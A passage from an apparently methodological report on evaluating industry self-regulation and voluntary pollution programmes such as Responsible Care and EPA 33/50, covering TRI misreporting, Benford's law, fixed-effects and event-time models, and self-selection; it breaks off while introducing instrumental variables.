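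The lower threshold could also have improved the fit with Benford's law without any plant becoming more careful. Cutting it from 25,000 pounds to 100 brought in many plants that handle little lead. Their reports would spread the data over a wider range, and figures with a wider range tend to fit the law better. Comparing only the plants that reported both before and after the rule would help to separate this explanation from more careful reporting.

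Osiecki and colleagues (2024), in *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law*, examined the total releases reported by 7,684 sites in areas that had experienced declared floods. The observed share of each first digit differed from the share expected under Benford's Law by 0.345 percentage points on average. They took this as a sign that the data contain no widespread errors or manipulation.

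The paper is too careless to rely on heavily. It describes TRI reporting as voluntary, although the law requires it. It also says that its score of 0.00345 lies between 0 and 0.0006, where the upper limit is probably a misprint for 0.006. The paper does not contradict De Marchi and Hamilton, because it tests each site's total for all chemicals together, and inaccurate lead reports could easily go unnoticed in totals that consist mostly of other substances.

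A bigger problem is that Benford's law cannot detect the kind of misreporting that people worry about most. If every plant reported half of what it released, the figures that should begin with 2 or 3 would begin with 1. Under the law, 17.6 percent of figures begin with 2 and 12.5 percent begin with 3, which add up to the 30.1 percent it predicts for 1. The shares of the other digits also match, so the halved data pass the test. They would pass even if each plant understated its releases by a different proportion, so long as the proportion was unrelated to the size of the true figure.

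The Benford's law test also cannot detect a plant that files no report, or a single wild error like Boeing's. Failing the test does not prove dishonesty, because first digits can be distorted by rounding or by many similar plants using the same emission factor. The test is useful for finding chemicals that deserve a closer look, but passing it is very weak evidence that the reported pounds are correct.

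### When misreporting biases an evaluation

Evidence that plants misreport does not by itself invalidate a comparison of members with non-members. Let E be a plant's true releases and r the share of them that it reports, so that its reported releases are R = rE. The share is below 1 for a plant that underreports, and for Boeing it was far above 1. Between one year and a later one,

R₂/R₁ = (r₂/r₁) × (E₂/E₁)

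If the plant reports the same share of its releases in both years, r₂/r₁ is 1 and the reported percentage change equals the true percentage change. A plant that always reports 60 percent of its releases will report a 10 percent cut when it makes a 10 percent cut. The share can also differ between members and non-members, as long as it stays constant within each group.

Under-reporting becomes a problem if joining a programme changes the share of releases that firms report. In this example, members and non-members start with the same true releases and both cut them by 10 percent, so the programme has no effect. Non-members report 80 percent of their releases throughout, while members go from reporting 80 percent to reporting all of them.

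| | True releases | Share reported | Reported releases | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 → 90 | 80% → 100% | 80 → 90 | +12.5% |
| Non-members | 100 → 90 | 80% → 80% | 80 → 72 | −10% |

Members appear to have increased their releases by 12.5 percent, while non-members' releases fell by 10 percent. Members therefore appear to pollute 25 percent more than they would have without the programme (1.125 / 0.9 = 1.25). An evaluator would conclude that the programme was harmful, when it only made members report more honestly.

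Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives the general result. Writing Δ for a change over time,

Δln R(members) − Δln R(non-members) = [Δln E(members) − Δln E(non-members)] + [Δln r(members) − Δln r(non-members)]

The evaluator can calculate the left-hand side. The first bracket is the true difference, and the second is the reporting bias. A small change in reporting can create a bias as large as the effects that evaluators look for. If members raised the share of their releases that they report from 80 percent to 84 percent and nothing else changed, their reported releases would rise by 5 percent, and the EPA's checks on unusually large changes would be unlikely to detect it.

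There are good reasons to think membership could change reporting. The EPA notes that many trade associations write guidance to help plants calculate their TRI figures. Responsible Care also required firms to appoint managers and keep records, and Zahran and colleagues think such investments improved the reporting of lead without extra threat of punishment.

Better reporting can also lower the figures. The errors that ProPublica uncovered were mostly overstatements, so a programme that helped its members correct such errors would appear to cut pollution even if emissions stayed the same. Members may also choose the lowest estimate the rules allow in order to look good. The direction of the bias is therefore hard to predict.

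Comparing levels is riskier than comparing percentage changes, because even a constant reporting error does not cancel out. If members report 90 percent of their releases and non-members 60 percent, members will appear to pollute 50 percent more even if the two groups' emissions are identical. The refinery study suggests that gaps between plants can be much larger. If the modelling is right, one refinery reported about a seventh of its benzene and another about a twenty-eighth, so if two such refineries reported the same amount, their actual emissions would differ by a factor of four. Changes in pounds have a similar problem, since a plant that reports 60 percent of its releases will show only 60 percent of the pounds it cuts.

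Random errors unrelated to membership matter less because they tend to average out, but one huge error can distort the total for a small group of members. Suppose that 100 member plants each report 164 pounds of chromium, as Boeing did in 2015. The next year, 99 of them report a 10 percent cut, and the last makes Boeing's mistake and reports 5,556 pounds. The group's total would appear to rise by 23 percent. Averaging the logarithms of each plant's change instead gives a fall of nearly 7 percent, which is much closer to the truth. This is one reason researchers often work with logarithms, although they then have to decide what to do with plants that report zero.

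TRI forms could help with the more serious problem because plants must enter a code for the basis of each estimate, such as measurement or an emission factor. An evaluator could check whether members changed methods more often than non-members around the time they joined, and whether the results held among plants that kept the same method. But an evaluator could not tell from the code whether a plant had begun to count a vent it used to ignore.

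## The first comparison of Responsible Care members with non-members

In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox, two business school researchers, published a comparison of Responsible Care members with non-members, which the chemical associations had never made. They matched the TRI reports of American chemical plants for 1987 to 1996 with a commercial database of employee numbers. They could match 3,606 of 4,221 plants, which belonged to about 1,500 firms. The number of firms in Responsible Care grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and these firms owned about a third of the plants.

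### From pounds to a score

Large plants usually release more pollution than small ones, and plants that make synthetic fibres usually release more than plants that bottle industrial gases. King and Lenox therefore scored each plant against others in the same line of business.

They first added up each plant's releases of the 246 chemicals that had been on the TRI list throughout, weighting each by its toxicity. The weights came from an EPA rule on accidental spills, which sets the quantity of each chemical that triggers emergency action. That quantity is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Other toxicity scales rank chemicals quite differently. One from Purdue University had a correlation of only 0.13 with theirs, but using it did not change the findings.

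Next they predicted what each plant should have released. For every sub-industry (a four-digit code in the government's classification, such as 2813 for industrial gases) and every year, they fitted

E* = a + b·s + c·s²

where s is the plant's size in employees and E* is its expected toxicity-weighted emissions. The difference between actual and expected emissions, E − E*, is the residual. They divided it by a measure of how far plants in that group usually strayed from the prediction and called the result relative emissions. A positive score means that a plant is dirtier than others of its size and kind. A firm's score is the average of its plants' scores, weighted by size.

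The formula makes the employee numbers look more reliable than they were. The database covered only 1996, so King and Lenox estimated the numbers for earlier years from the production ratios in the TRI, and small errors in those ratios compound over the years.

They measured yearly improvement in two ways. Relative improvement is the fall in a firm's score from one year to the next. Absolute improvement is the fall in its weighted emissions, divided by the average of the two years. Suppose a plant was predicted to release 40 weighted pounds but released 55, and plants like it typically miss the prediction by 10. Its score is 1.5. A year later the whole sub-industry is cleaner, so the prediction is 30, and the plant releases 45. Its absolute improvement is 10/50, or 20 percent. But it is still 15 above the prediction, so if the typical miss is still 10, its score is unchanged and its relative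 improvement is zero, because it has only kept pace with the sub-industry.

### Who joined

Dirtier firms and firms in dirtier sub-industries were more likely to be members in 1990. King and Lenox used a probit model, which estimates a firm's probability of membership from its characteristics. By their estimates, a firm with a 9 percent chance of membership, about the average, would have a 12 percent chance if its relative emissions were one standard deviation higher.

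Large firms, firms that mainly made chemicals and firms with famous names also joined more often. To measure fame, King and Lenox gave business students lists of company names and recorded how many they recognised. The pattern fits firms joining to protect the industry's reputation, but also firms joining to shield themselves from scrutiny.

### Members improved more slowly

King and Lenox then pooled 8,908 observations from 1990 onwards, each covering one firm in one year, and fitted

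improvement = β·x + δ·M + e

M is 1 if the firm was a member that year and 0 if not. The x variables are the firm's relative emissions, its sub-industries' emissions, its size, its fame and its focus on chemicals, and e is the unexplained remainder. δ is the difference in yearly improvement between members and non-members that are alike on these measures. If Responsible Care worked and the groups did not differ in other ways, δ would be positive. They estimated δ four times.

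| Relative improvement per year, members minus non-members | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, pooled | −0.045 | 0.014 |
| Firms, with fixed effects | −0.070 | 0.040 |
| Plants, pooled | −0.021 | 0.008 |
| Plants, with fixed effects | −0.009 | 0.021 |

In the pooled data, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap is too large to put down to chance, but it isn't enormous. Firms' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8, and members fell behind non-members by about 6 percent of that each year.

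The gap also depends heavily on adjusting for how dirty firms were to begin with. The raw correlation between membership and relative improvement was close to zero, at −0.004. But dirty firms generally improved faster than clean ones, by 0.127 a year for each extra point of relative emissions, and members started out dirtier. The published correlations imply that members' relative emissions scores were about 0.2 higher on average, so members should have improved faster than non-members by roughly 0.03 a year. They did not, and that shortfall makes up most of the 0.045 gap.

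### What fixed effects change

Members may differ from non-members in ways that nobody recorded. Perhaps their plants are older, or their sub-industry codes cover several different processes. If such differences affect improvement, the pooled regression will attribute their effects, good or bad, to Responsible Care.

A fixed-effects model deals with the permanent ones. It gives each firm i its own constant, α_i, which absorbs everything about the firm that stays the same over the period:

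improvement_it = α_i + β·x_it + δ·M_it + e_it

Estimating this is equivalent to subtracting each firm's own average from every variable, so the model compares a firm only with itself in other years. For a firm that joined halfway through a six-year record, M is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Its average is 0.5, so subtracting it leaves −0.5 in the first three years and +0.5 in the last three. The model can therefore be used to test whether improvement was faster in the second half. For a firm that was a member in all six years, M is always 1, so the subtraction leaves only zeros. A firm that never joined also has only zeros.

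So the estimate of δ comes entirely from firms that joined or left after 1990. Membership grew by only 30 firms in that time, and the 130 founding members contribute to the estimate only if they left. The calculation removes most of the evidence about Responsible Care along with the unrecorded differences.

At the firm level, the result lost its statistical significance because the standard error nearly tripled, even though the gap grew from −0.045 to −0.070. The 95 percent interval runs from about −0.15 to +0.01. At the plant level, the gap shrank towards zero. Neither result shows that members and non-members improved equally fast.

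The firms that switched may also be unrepresentative of the rest. Fame strongly predicted membership in 1990 but did not significantly predict who joined later, so the later joiners were probably not the household names that had most at stake. A firm that joined in 1994 had five years to finish adopting the codes but only two years of data in which to show a change. The model also treats leaving as the reverse of joining, although a firm that resigns does not remove its pollution controls.

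King and Lenox warned against claiming strongly that Responsible Care had slowed its members' improvement, but they were more confident that it had not speeded it up, since all four estimates were negative. Their conclusion seems right for the programme's first six or seven years. In their summary, they rated the claim that members improved less as only weakly supported, and *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) again described the evidence for it as weak.

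Lenox was blunter in public, calling the findings "a black eye for the chemical industry" in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The article reported that members had improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. The vice president of Responsible Care replied that the programme had changed a good deal that year and now included outside verification of a new security code. King recalled in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry resisted the research at first and then responded constructively.

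### The authors' doubts

King and Lenox acknowledged several problems with their comparison. Members might report their emissions more carefully than other firms, and so look dirtier than they are. They might also have more productive workers. Because the model measures a plant's size by its number of employees, an automated plant that makes twice as much per worker would seem to pollute too much for its size.

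These doubts matter because the pooled regression adjusts for how dirty a firm was at the start. A score that is high because of a spill should fall the next year without any effort, but there is no reason to expect a fall if the score is high because the firm counts every leaking valve. The regression predicts a fall in both cases, and members then seem to underperform. King and Lenox similarly pointed out that if the 1990 figures overstated members' emissions, members may have had fewer easy improvements left to make.

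Fixed effects remove this problem unless joining the programme changes how a firm reports.

Emissions also don't fall smoothly. A plant may release about the same amount for years, then install a scrubber and halve its emissions in a few months. Accidents, start-up problems and maintenance also cause unusual releases. Yearly improvement is therefore mostly noise, and the pooled firm-level model explained less than 7 percent of its variation. A modest but real effect could easily go undetected, particularly one that depended on a few dozen firms.

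King and Lenox blamed the disappointing result on the lack of penalties, and contrasted Responsible Care with INPO, which was backed by the NRC. Their explanation is reasonable, but their data could not test it because every member in the sample belonged to the same programme, which had no sanctions.

### Non-members speeded up

Over the whole period, the chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50 percent. Relative improvement cannot show this decline, because the average score in each sub-industry is defined as zero every year. King and Lenox therefore used absolute improvement to compare 1987–89 with 1990–96. They counted a firm as a member in the early years if it already belonged to the association.

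The table shows how much faster emissions fell in the later period than in the earlier one, in percentage points a year. Each figure for members is the sum of two published coefficients.

| | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, pooled | +10.8 | +1.7 |
| Firms, with fixed effects | +11.9 | +1.1 |
| Plants, pooled | +13.1 | +5.7 |
| Plants, with fixed effects | +19.3 | +10.7 |

Non-members' rate of improvement rose sharply after 1990. King and Lenox wrote that members were improving no faster than before, which fairly describes the first two rows. In the plant data, members' rate also rose, but only about half as much as non-members'.

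Here the difference between the groups stays significant even with fixed effects, because every long-standing member now contributes to the estimate. All of them went from the early period to the later one, so the model can compare each firm's record before and after 1990.

However, the early period contains at most three yearly changes, all from the first years in which plants had to file TRI reports, when their methods were probably least settled. Reporting thresholds may also have made the smaller non-members appear to improve more than they did, since a firm whose reported releases fell to zero got the highest possible score for improvement.

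### When a programme helps outsiders

If the figures are taken at face value, Responsible Care may have improved the industry, but mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have drawn the attention of activists and regulators to firms that had not joined. Non-members could also have copied members' methods, or cleaned up because members that bought from them insisted.

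Let m be the programme's effect on members' emissions and s the spillover, its effect on non-members'. Apart from self-selection, a comparison of the two groups measures

m − s

when the benefit to the public depends on both. If the programme cuts everyone's emissions by 10 percent, the difference is zero and the programme looks useless. If it cuts members' emissions by 10 percent and non-members' by 15, it looks harmful.

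Lyon and Maxwell (2007), in *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered*, argued that when a government programme offers firms publicity and technical help, useful information is likely to reach firms that did not take part. After the early phases of even a successful programme, it may therefore be impossible to detect any difference between participants and non-participants. They expected such programmes to spread cheap ways of cutting pollution only where the information was not commercially sensitive. Much of what Responsible Care offered, such as workshops on managing waste, seems to meet that condition.

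Zhou and colleagues studied 33/50, a voluntary EPA programme to cut toxic releases. They separated the effect of taking part from the effect of the programme, and estimated both spillovers and participation. They found that ignoring spillovers could lead researchers to seriously underestimate what the programme had achieved.

Spillovers could explain why members fell behind only if non-members gained more from Responsible Care than members did, and King and Lenox had no direct evidence of that. Their figures fit other explanations equally well. Members may have relaxed once the programme's good name protected them, while public pressure and more efficient production, which Lenox credited for the industry's overall progress, continued to drive improvement at other firms. Researchers could test for spillovers by checking whether non-members that traded with members improved faster than non-members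 that did not.

### Share prices after accidents

Responsible Care was also meant to repair the industry's reputation, and the evidence that it did so is more favourable. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) studied how the share prices of other chemical firms changed when one firm had an accident, using a sample of 735 firms from 1980 to 2000.

They searched newspapers for fires, explosions and leaks at chemical plants and refineries. Of 359 possible accidents, they could establish the date, place, severity and firm responsible for 123. They excluded Bhopal as too extreme, 15 accidents that hurt nobody, and 15 that coincided with other company news, leaving 92.

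They used roughly the previous year's prices to estimate how each firm's shares normally moved with the market. From this they predicted the firm's return on each day after an accident, subtracted the prediction from the actual return, and added up the differences over five days. If a firm's shares usually move exactly with the market but fall 3 percent in a week when the market falls 2 percent, the abnormal return is −1 percent.

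Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their share value. The loss was about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible after that. Barnett and King tested whether investors were just forgetting Bhopal by adding the time since the disaster to their model, and found that it had no significant effect.

They also found that, before the programme, an accident at a member of the association hurt other firms' shares more than an accident elsewhere, by about 0.8 percentage points. This extra damage disappeared once the programme existed. But when another firm had an accident, members' own shares were no better protected than non-members'. The benefit went to the whole industry, so a comparison of members' and non-members' losses would have missed it. This fits Lenox (2006), *The Role of Private Decentralized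 Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, which used ten years of data on the chemical industry and found evidence that firms took part to maintain an institution that benefited everyone, rather than to get something reserved for members.

None of this shows that the plants became safer. A share price reflects what investors expect a firm to earn, including what new regulations, lawsuits and boycotts might cost it. Investors might react less to an accident because they believe members run their plants well, or because the association has spent millions on advertising and members have given thousands of plant tours, so that neighbours and politicians are less alarmed. Barnett and King favoured outreach as the explanation and thought it could work however well members performed, but they did not measure how much communication took place.

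The second possibility is not reassuring for people living near a plant, because if an accident no longer hurts the rest of the industry, other firms have less reason to press the careless one to improve. The study also cannot show whether accidents became rarer, because its sample contains only the accidents that happened. The average loss per accident could be the same whether the programme halved the number of accidents or doubled it.

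## The 33/50 programme and the timing of effects

King and Lenox's data may end too early to show an effect that took years to appear. Evaluators of 33/50, the EPA's voluntary programme to cut toxic releases, have argued about timing in much more detail. A government agency ran 33/50, so it was not industry self-regulation, but it is relevant here because firms chose whether to join, nobody punished those that did little, and its evaluators used the same TRI reports. Several teams analysed the programme and reached opposite conclusions.

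### A target measured from 1988

In early 1991 the EPA asked companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. According to Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, the agency wrote first to the 509 companies that released the most, and in July to 4,534 others. By 1995 it had invited 10,167 companies and 1,294 had accepted. Each participant had to file a plan, and more than 82 percent set a specific target, but the EPA could not enforce these targets. In return the agency offered technical advice, certificates and good publicity.

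Vidovic and Khanna (2011) recount in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* that the EPA reported reaching its 50 percent goal in 1994, a year early. The 1988 baseline helped, because it counted reductions made before any firm had joined. Bi and Khanna (2008) report in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* that releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 57.6 percent between 1988 and 1995, but had already fallen by 29.5 percent by 1991, when the first firms joined. By the EPA's own count, only 28 percent of the total fall came in those first three years, which is still a large share for a period when the programme had barely begun.

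Other chemicals in the TRI offer a rough comparison. Between 1990 and 1996, their releases fell by 25 percent, while releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 52 percent. But the 17 included two chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, was phasing those out anyway. Without those two, releases fell by 45 percent.

### Year effects and the choice of firms

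Two economists named Khanna have worked on 33/50, and they disagree. Madhu Khanna wrote the first major evaluation with Lisa Damon, and later worked with Xiang Bi. Neha Khanna worked with Martina Vidovic.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry. After correcting for self-selection, they found that participation led to a statistically significant decline in releases over 1991–93. Innes and Sam put their estimate at less than 19 percent. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, followed manufacturing firms in 19 industry groups until 1995 and attributed the decline to an independent trend.

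The main reason for the disagreement is a term that Khanna and Damon left out and Vidovic and Khanna included. A model with this term looks like

ln Y_it = α_i + λ_t + δ·P_it + e_it

Y_it is firm i's releases in year t, and α_i is the firm's own constant, as in King and Lenox's fixed-effects model. P_it is 1 once the firm has joined and 0 before. λ_t is a year effect, which captures any percentage change that all firms shared in year t. Participation could only begin in 1991, and releases were falling everywhere after that. If the model omits λ_t, δ, the coefficient on P_it, includes part of that general fall.

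Vidovic and Khanna also allowed for the reductions firms had made before 1991. But year effects remove only the trend among the non-participants in the sample, so the choice of sample matters too. Their 2011 paper gives the raw reductions for several samples.

| Fall in releases of the 17 chemicals, 1991–95 | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| 368 publicly traded firms | 42.4% | 43.6% |
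| 7,430 firms in the EPA's records | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| 2,034 plants owned by publicly traded participants | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| 8,583 eligible plants | 50.9% | 38.6% |

Publicly traded companies that declined the invitation to join 33/50 cut their releases as much as those that accepted. In the full records, which add thousands of mostly private companies, participants cut theirs by 11 percentage points more than non-participants. Whether an evaluator finds a gap therefore depends on the sample, even before estimating any model. The larger sample describes the programme better, but its non-participants are probably less similar to the participants than those in the smaller sample.

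### Pounds or percentages

Innes and Sam followed 319 manufacturing firms from 1989 to 1995. Even with year effects included, they estimated that participation had cut releases by more than 45 percent of participants' 1990 level.

Innes and Sam's model, unlike the one above, uses toxicity-weighted releases in pounds rather than logarithms, which could explain much of their result. In 1990 the average participant released 0.90 million weighted pounds and the average non-participant 0.12 million. If both groups had then cut their releases by 34 percent, the average cut among non-participants between 1991 and 1995, participants' releases would have fallen by about 0.30 million pounds and non-participants' by 0.04 million. A year effect in pounds can remove only the 0.04 million, so the other 0.26 million would appear as an effect of the programme even if the programme had none. That is nearly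 two thirds of the 0.41 million that Innes and Sam estimated.

This calculation is rough, since their model also adjusts for changes in firm size and for self-selection, and it doesn't explain the whole effect. Participants' average cut was 50 percent, compared with 34 percent for the others, so a difference remains in percentage terms, but the 45 percent figure is probably too high.

### Which chemicals, and which plants

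Bi and Khanna describe a 2006 study by Gamper-Rabindran, who excluded the two ozone-depleting chemicals from her analysis because the law required firms to stop using them. She found that the programme led to significant reductions in some industries but not in others. Vidovic and Khanna count her overall result, like their own, as evidence against the programme.

The two ozone-depleting chemicals made up about 14 percent of releases in 1988 and fell by 86 percent, while the other 15 fell by 40 percent, so the two account for roughly a quarter of the decline in the EPA's total. They matter much less to a comparison of participants with non-participants, because the treaty applied to both. Bi and Khanna estimated the effect separately and got −0.30 for the 15 chemicals and −0.29 for the two. Leaving out the ozone-depleting chemicals therefore cannot explain why others found no effect.

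Gamper-Rabindran had no records of which plants took part, so she assumed that every plant of a participating firm did. But the EPA counted a firm as a participant even if only one of its plants joined. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, used records for individual plants and found that releases fell significantly faster at participating plants. The following figures are from their 2008 conference draft and may differ from the printed ones. The participating firms owned more than 5,800 plants, but only 1,033 took part. Across 12,463 plants, taking part lowered the yearly change in log releases by 0.35. When Bi and Khanna treated every plant of a participating firm as a participant, the estimate shrank to 0.06.

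The larger figure is hard to believe. A gap of 0.35 each year would leave a participating plant's releases about 75 percent below a similar non-participant's after four years. In the raw figures for 8,583 plants, participants' releases fell only about 20 percent further than the others' over the same period. The regression gives a small plant's percentage change as much weight as a large one's, while the totals mostly reflect large plants. Correcting for self-selection can also widen a gap. Both effects would have to be large to reconcile the two numbers.

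Vidovic and Khanna (2011) compared 126 participating plants with 1,908 others whose parent firms had also joined. They reasoned that a plant gained nothing extra by committing itself, since the firm got the publicity anyway. They concluded that participation did not reduce releases. Their main estimates are −0.56, −0.54 and −0.84, depending on how they treat inspections and enforcement, and the last is statistically significant. The 95 percent interval for the first runs from a 75 percent reduction to a 29 percent increase. These results are weak evidence of no effect, and the point estimates are larger than most of the reductions other evaluators claimed.

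Comparing plants within the same firm can also hide a real effect. If a company that joined cut releases at all its plants, its committed plants and its other plants would improve together, and the programme would look ineffective. Spillover causes the same problem in comparisons between members and non-members.

Vidovic and Khanna applied Bi and Khanna's method to their own larger sample, using participation records from the same research firm. They got a positive coefficient, significant at the 10 percent level, which would mean that participants' releases rose. Their year effects also differed from Bi and Khanna's. Neither pair of researchers identifies the difference in the data or the programming that reversed the result.

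### What happened before firms joined

If participants were already improving faster than other firms before the launch, an evaluator may credit the programme with the earlier trend. The samples differ on whether they were. In Innes and Sam's data, participants cut their toxicity-weighted releases by 18.5 percent between 1988 and 1990, while non-participants cut theirs by 35.5 percent. Figures in Vidovic and Khanna (2011), *Sensitivity Analysis*, a supplement to their paper, imply that participants made the larger cut in unweighted pounds, about 24 percent compared with 12 percent for non-participants.

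Anticipation is a separate problem, because firms may act on what they expect to happen. In 1990 Congress put the 33/50 chemicals on a list of hazardous air pollutants, and Bi and Khanna note that firms expected strict standards to follow around 2000. A plant that cut its benzene releases in 1993 may have been preparing for those standards. A firm can also anticipate the programme itself by starting its cuts after it decides to join but before it signs. These early cuts are an effect of the programme, but a before-and-after comparison counts them as part of the baseline. Because 33/50 measured progress from 1988, firms at least had no reason to postpone cuts until they joined.

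### An event-time model

A single coefficient δ averages all the years after joining and ignores the years before. An event-time model replaces it with one coefficient for each year relative to joining:

ln Y_it = α_i + λ_t + Σ δ_k·D_it(k) + e_it

D_it(k) is 1 if firm i joined exactly k years before year t, and 0 otherwise. For a firm that joined in 1991, D(0) is 1 in 1991, D(4) is 1 in 1995 and D(−3) is 1 in 1988. For a firm that never joined, every D is 0. The sum leaves out k = −1, so each δ_k measures the gap between joiners and other firms k years after joining, relative to the gap in the year before joining.

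The coefficients for k = 0 and above are called lags. δ_0 is the effect in the year of joining, when a firm may have belonged for only a few months, and δ_4 is the effect four years later. The coefficients for k = −2 and below are called leads. If the releases of joiners and other firms followed parallel trends before joining, the leads should be close to zero. If δ_−3 is 0.20, joiners' releases relative to other firms' were about 22 percent higher three years before joining than just before joining, which means joiners were already improving faster than other firms.

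The leads cannot show whether that early improvement came from an existing trend or from firms preparing to join. If preparation is likely, the evaluator can use an earlier reference year, such as k = −3, so that cuts made before joining count as effects of the programme. TRI reports leave few earlier years to choose from, because they begin only four years before the first firms joined.

Late joiners also complicate the estimates. If the data end in 1995, a plant that joined in 1994 contributes only to δ_0 and δ_1, so δ_4 depends entirely on the plants that joined in 1991. Bi and Khanna separated the two groups and found a large reduction for the 1991 joiners and none for later ones. With a mixture like that, the estimated effect could grow with each lag just because the later joiners drop out of the estimate.

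### An effect that takes five years

In this invented example, a programme asks its members to replace old equipment as it wears out, so it has little effect at first. Without the programme, every firm's releases would fall by 3 pounds a year. The last column shows the event-time coefficient in pounds.

| Years since joining | Members | Non-members | Gap | Effect (δ_k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 117 | 97 | 20 | 0 |
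| −1 | 114 | 94 | 20 | 0 |
| 0 | 111 | 91 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 108 | 88 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 104 | 85 | 19 | −1 |
| 3 | 97 | 82 | 15 | −5 |
| 4 | 87 | 79 | 8 | −12 |
| 5 | 76 | 76 | 0 | −20 |

An evaluator with only two years of data would find an average effect of half a pound, too small to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation. By the fifth year, the programme has cut members' releases by 20 pounds, or 21 percent of the 96 pounds they would have released without it. An evaluator who estimated a single coefficient for all five years would report a cut of 7.6 pounds, well below the fifth-year cut.

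Researchers also dispute whether 33/50 worked slowly. In Vidovic and Khanna's 2011 model, this year's log releases depend on last year's, with a weight ρ. If joining lowers log releases by γ at once, it lowers them by γ + ργ the next year, and the total effect grows towards γ/(1 − ρ). Their first estimate of ρ is 0.765, so only 24 percent of the eventual effect arrives in the first year, 41 percent by the second and 74 percent by the fifth. Khanna and Damon's data end in 1993 and would have shown less than half of such an effect.

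Innes and Sam came closest to an event-time model by estimating a separate change for each year from 1992 to 1995. Added up, their estimates imply that participants' releases were lower by 0.35 million weighted pounds in 1992, 0.36 in 1993, 0.34 in 1994 and 0.41 in 1995. They concluded that 70 to 85 percent of the effect came in the first year, in which case a short window would have been enough.

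An effect that fast is possible, because a firm can sometimes switch to another solvent. *Inducing Pollution Prevention Adoption* reports that participants were 38 percent more likely than others to adopt practices that prevent pollution, so some of them did change how they worked. But firms may also have signed up when their cuts were already under way. Innes and Sam had data for 1989 and 1990 but did not estimate leads, which might have revealed this.

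### Data that arrive late

The EPA sent its first invitations in March 1991, choosing the companies by their 1988 figures. Plants had until July to report for 1990, so some of those companies may already have made large cuts that the agency could not see.

The TRI became public in 1989, shortly before the programme began, and Vidovic and Khanna point out that the new public record may have caused some of the reductions. The biggest polluters had the most to fear from it, and the EPA invited them to the programme first. Year effects would not remove this influence, because it was strongest for the firms most likely to participate.

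The evaluations also came too late to help the programme. Reports for 1995, its last year, were not due until July 1996, and Khanna and Damon published their evaluation in 1999.

### A reward for joining

The EPA said that 33/50 was "enforcement neutral", meaning that participants would get no relief from inspections. Innes and Sam tested this with records of inspections and enforcement actions under the Clean Air Act at 1,257 plants. Roughly half of the firms in the sample joined, and those that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 were about 12 percentage points more likely to do so. Innes and Sam estimated that by 1995 participation had reduced a plant's inspections by 37 percent in one model and its chance of being inspected by 26 percent in another. It had also reduced the chance of an enforcement action by 44 percent.

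The change in the raw numbers is smaller. After the programme began, the share of participants' plants that regulators inspected in an average year fell from 32 to 30 percent, while the share for non-participants rose from 25 to 28 percent. Some of that could have happened without any favour from the EPA, because a firm that joins just after an unusual run of inspections will probably get fewer afterwards. Innes and Sam's tests found no sign that unrecorded differences between firms had biased the result, but leads would again be a more direct check, because they would show whether inspections rose sharply just before firms joined.

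If the reward was real, it affects how to interpret the timing of reductions in an event-time model. A firm has most reason to join when it expects trouble from inspectors, which is also when it has most reason to cut its releases. Reductions in the years just after joining might then be a response to the inspectors, but the model would attribute them to the programme.

This also affects what we can learn from 33/50 about self-regulation. Vidovic and Khanna treat 33/50 as a programme that neither rewarded nor punished plants, and take their result as a warning about such programmes. If Innes and Sam are right, participants did get something valuable, which a trade association could not have offered without the regulator's help.

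## Instrumental variables and self-selection into Responsible Care

Trouble with regulators can lead a firm both to join a programme and to cut its pollution. An event-time model may reveal this if the cuts begin before the firm joins, but not if they begin in the year it joins. Fixed effects remove only those differences between firms that stay constant over time.

Economists often use instrumental variables to deal with self-selection. An instrument is something that makes some firms more likely to join for reasons unrelated to their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger applied the method to Responsible Care in a working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They published a revised version in 2013, in which they assessed the programme noticeably less favourably.

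### Bias in both directions

Suppose that Responsible Care has no effect and that pollution at a typical non-member falls by 10 percent. One firm joins because it has already ordered cleaner equipment and will meet the code anyway. Its pollution falls by 30 percent, so comparing it with non-members makes the programme appear to have cut pollution by an extra 20 percentage points. Another firm joins because its plants are old, its neighbours are complaining and it wants advice from other members. Its pollution falls by 2 percent, so in the same comparison the programme appears to have made the fall 8 points smaller.

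A membership list probably contains both kinds of firm, and an evaluator who doesn't know the proportions cannot say whether the bias makes the programme look better or worse than it is. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) accept that the bias could run in either direction in their study of Responsible Care, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*.

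Gamper-Rabindran and Finger make this criticism of the pooled estimates by King and Lenox, in which members improved more slowly than non-members. They also distrust the production ratios used in the earlier study's measure of plant size. They say a plant whose output fell by a fifth might report a ratio of 0.8, 8 or 80. They used each plant's yearly number of employees instead.

### How an instrument works

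A valid instrument must affect whether firms join Responsible Care, and it must affect the outcome only through joining. Researchers can check the first condition in the data, but they mostly have to rely on argument for the second, which economists call the exclusion restriction.

The usual procedure has two stages. The first predicts membership M from the instrument Z and the firm's other recorded characteristics x:

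M = π₀ + π₁Z + π₂x + v

The second replaces actual membership with the prediction, M̂:

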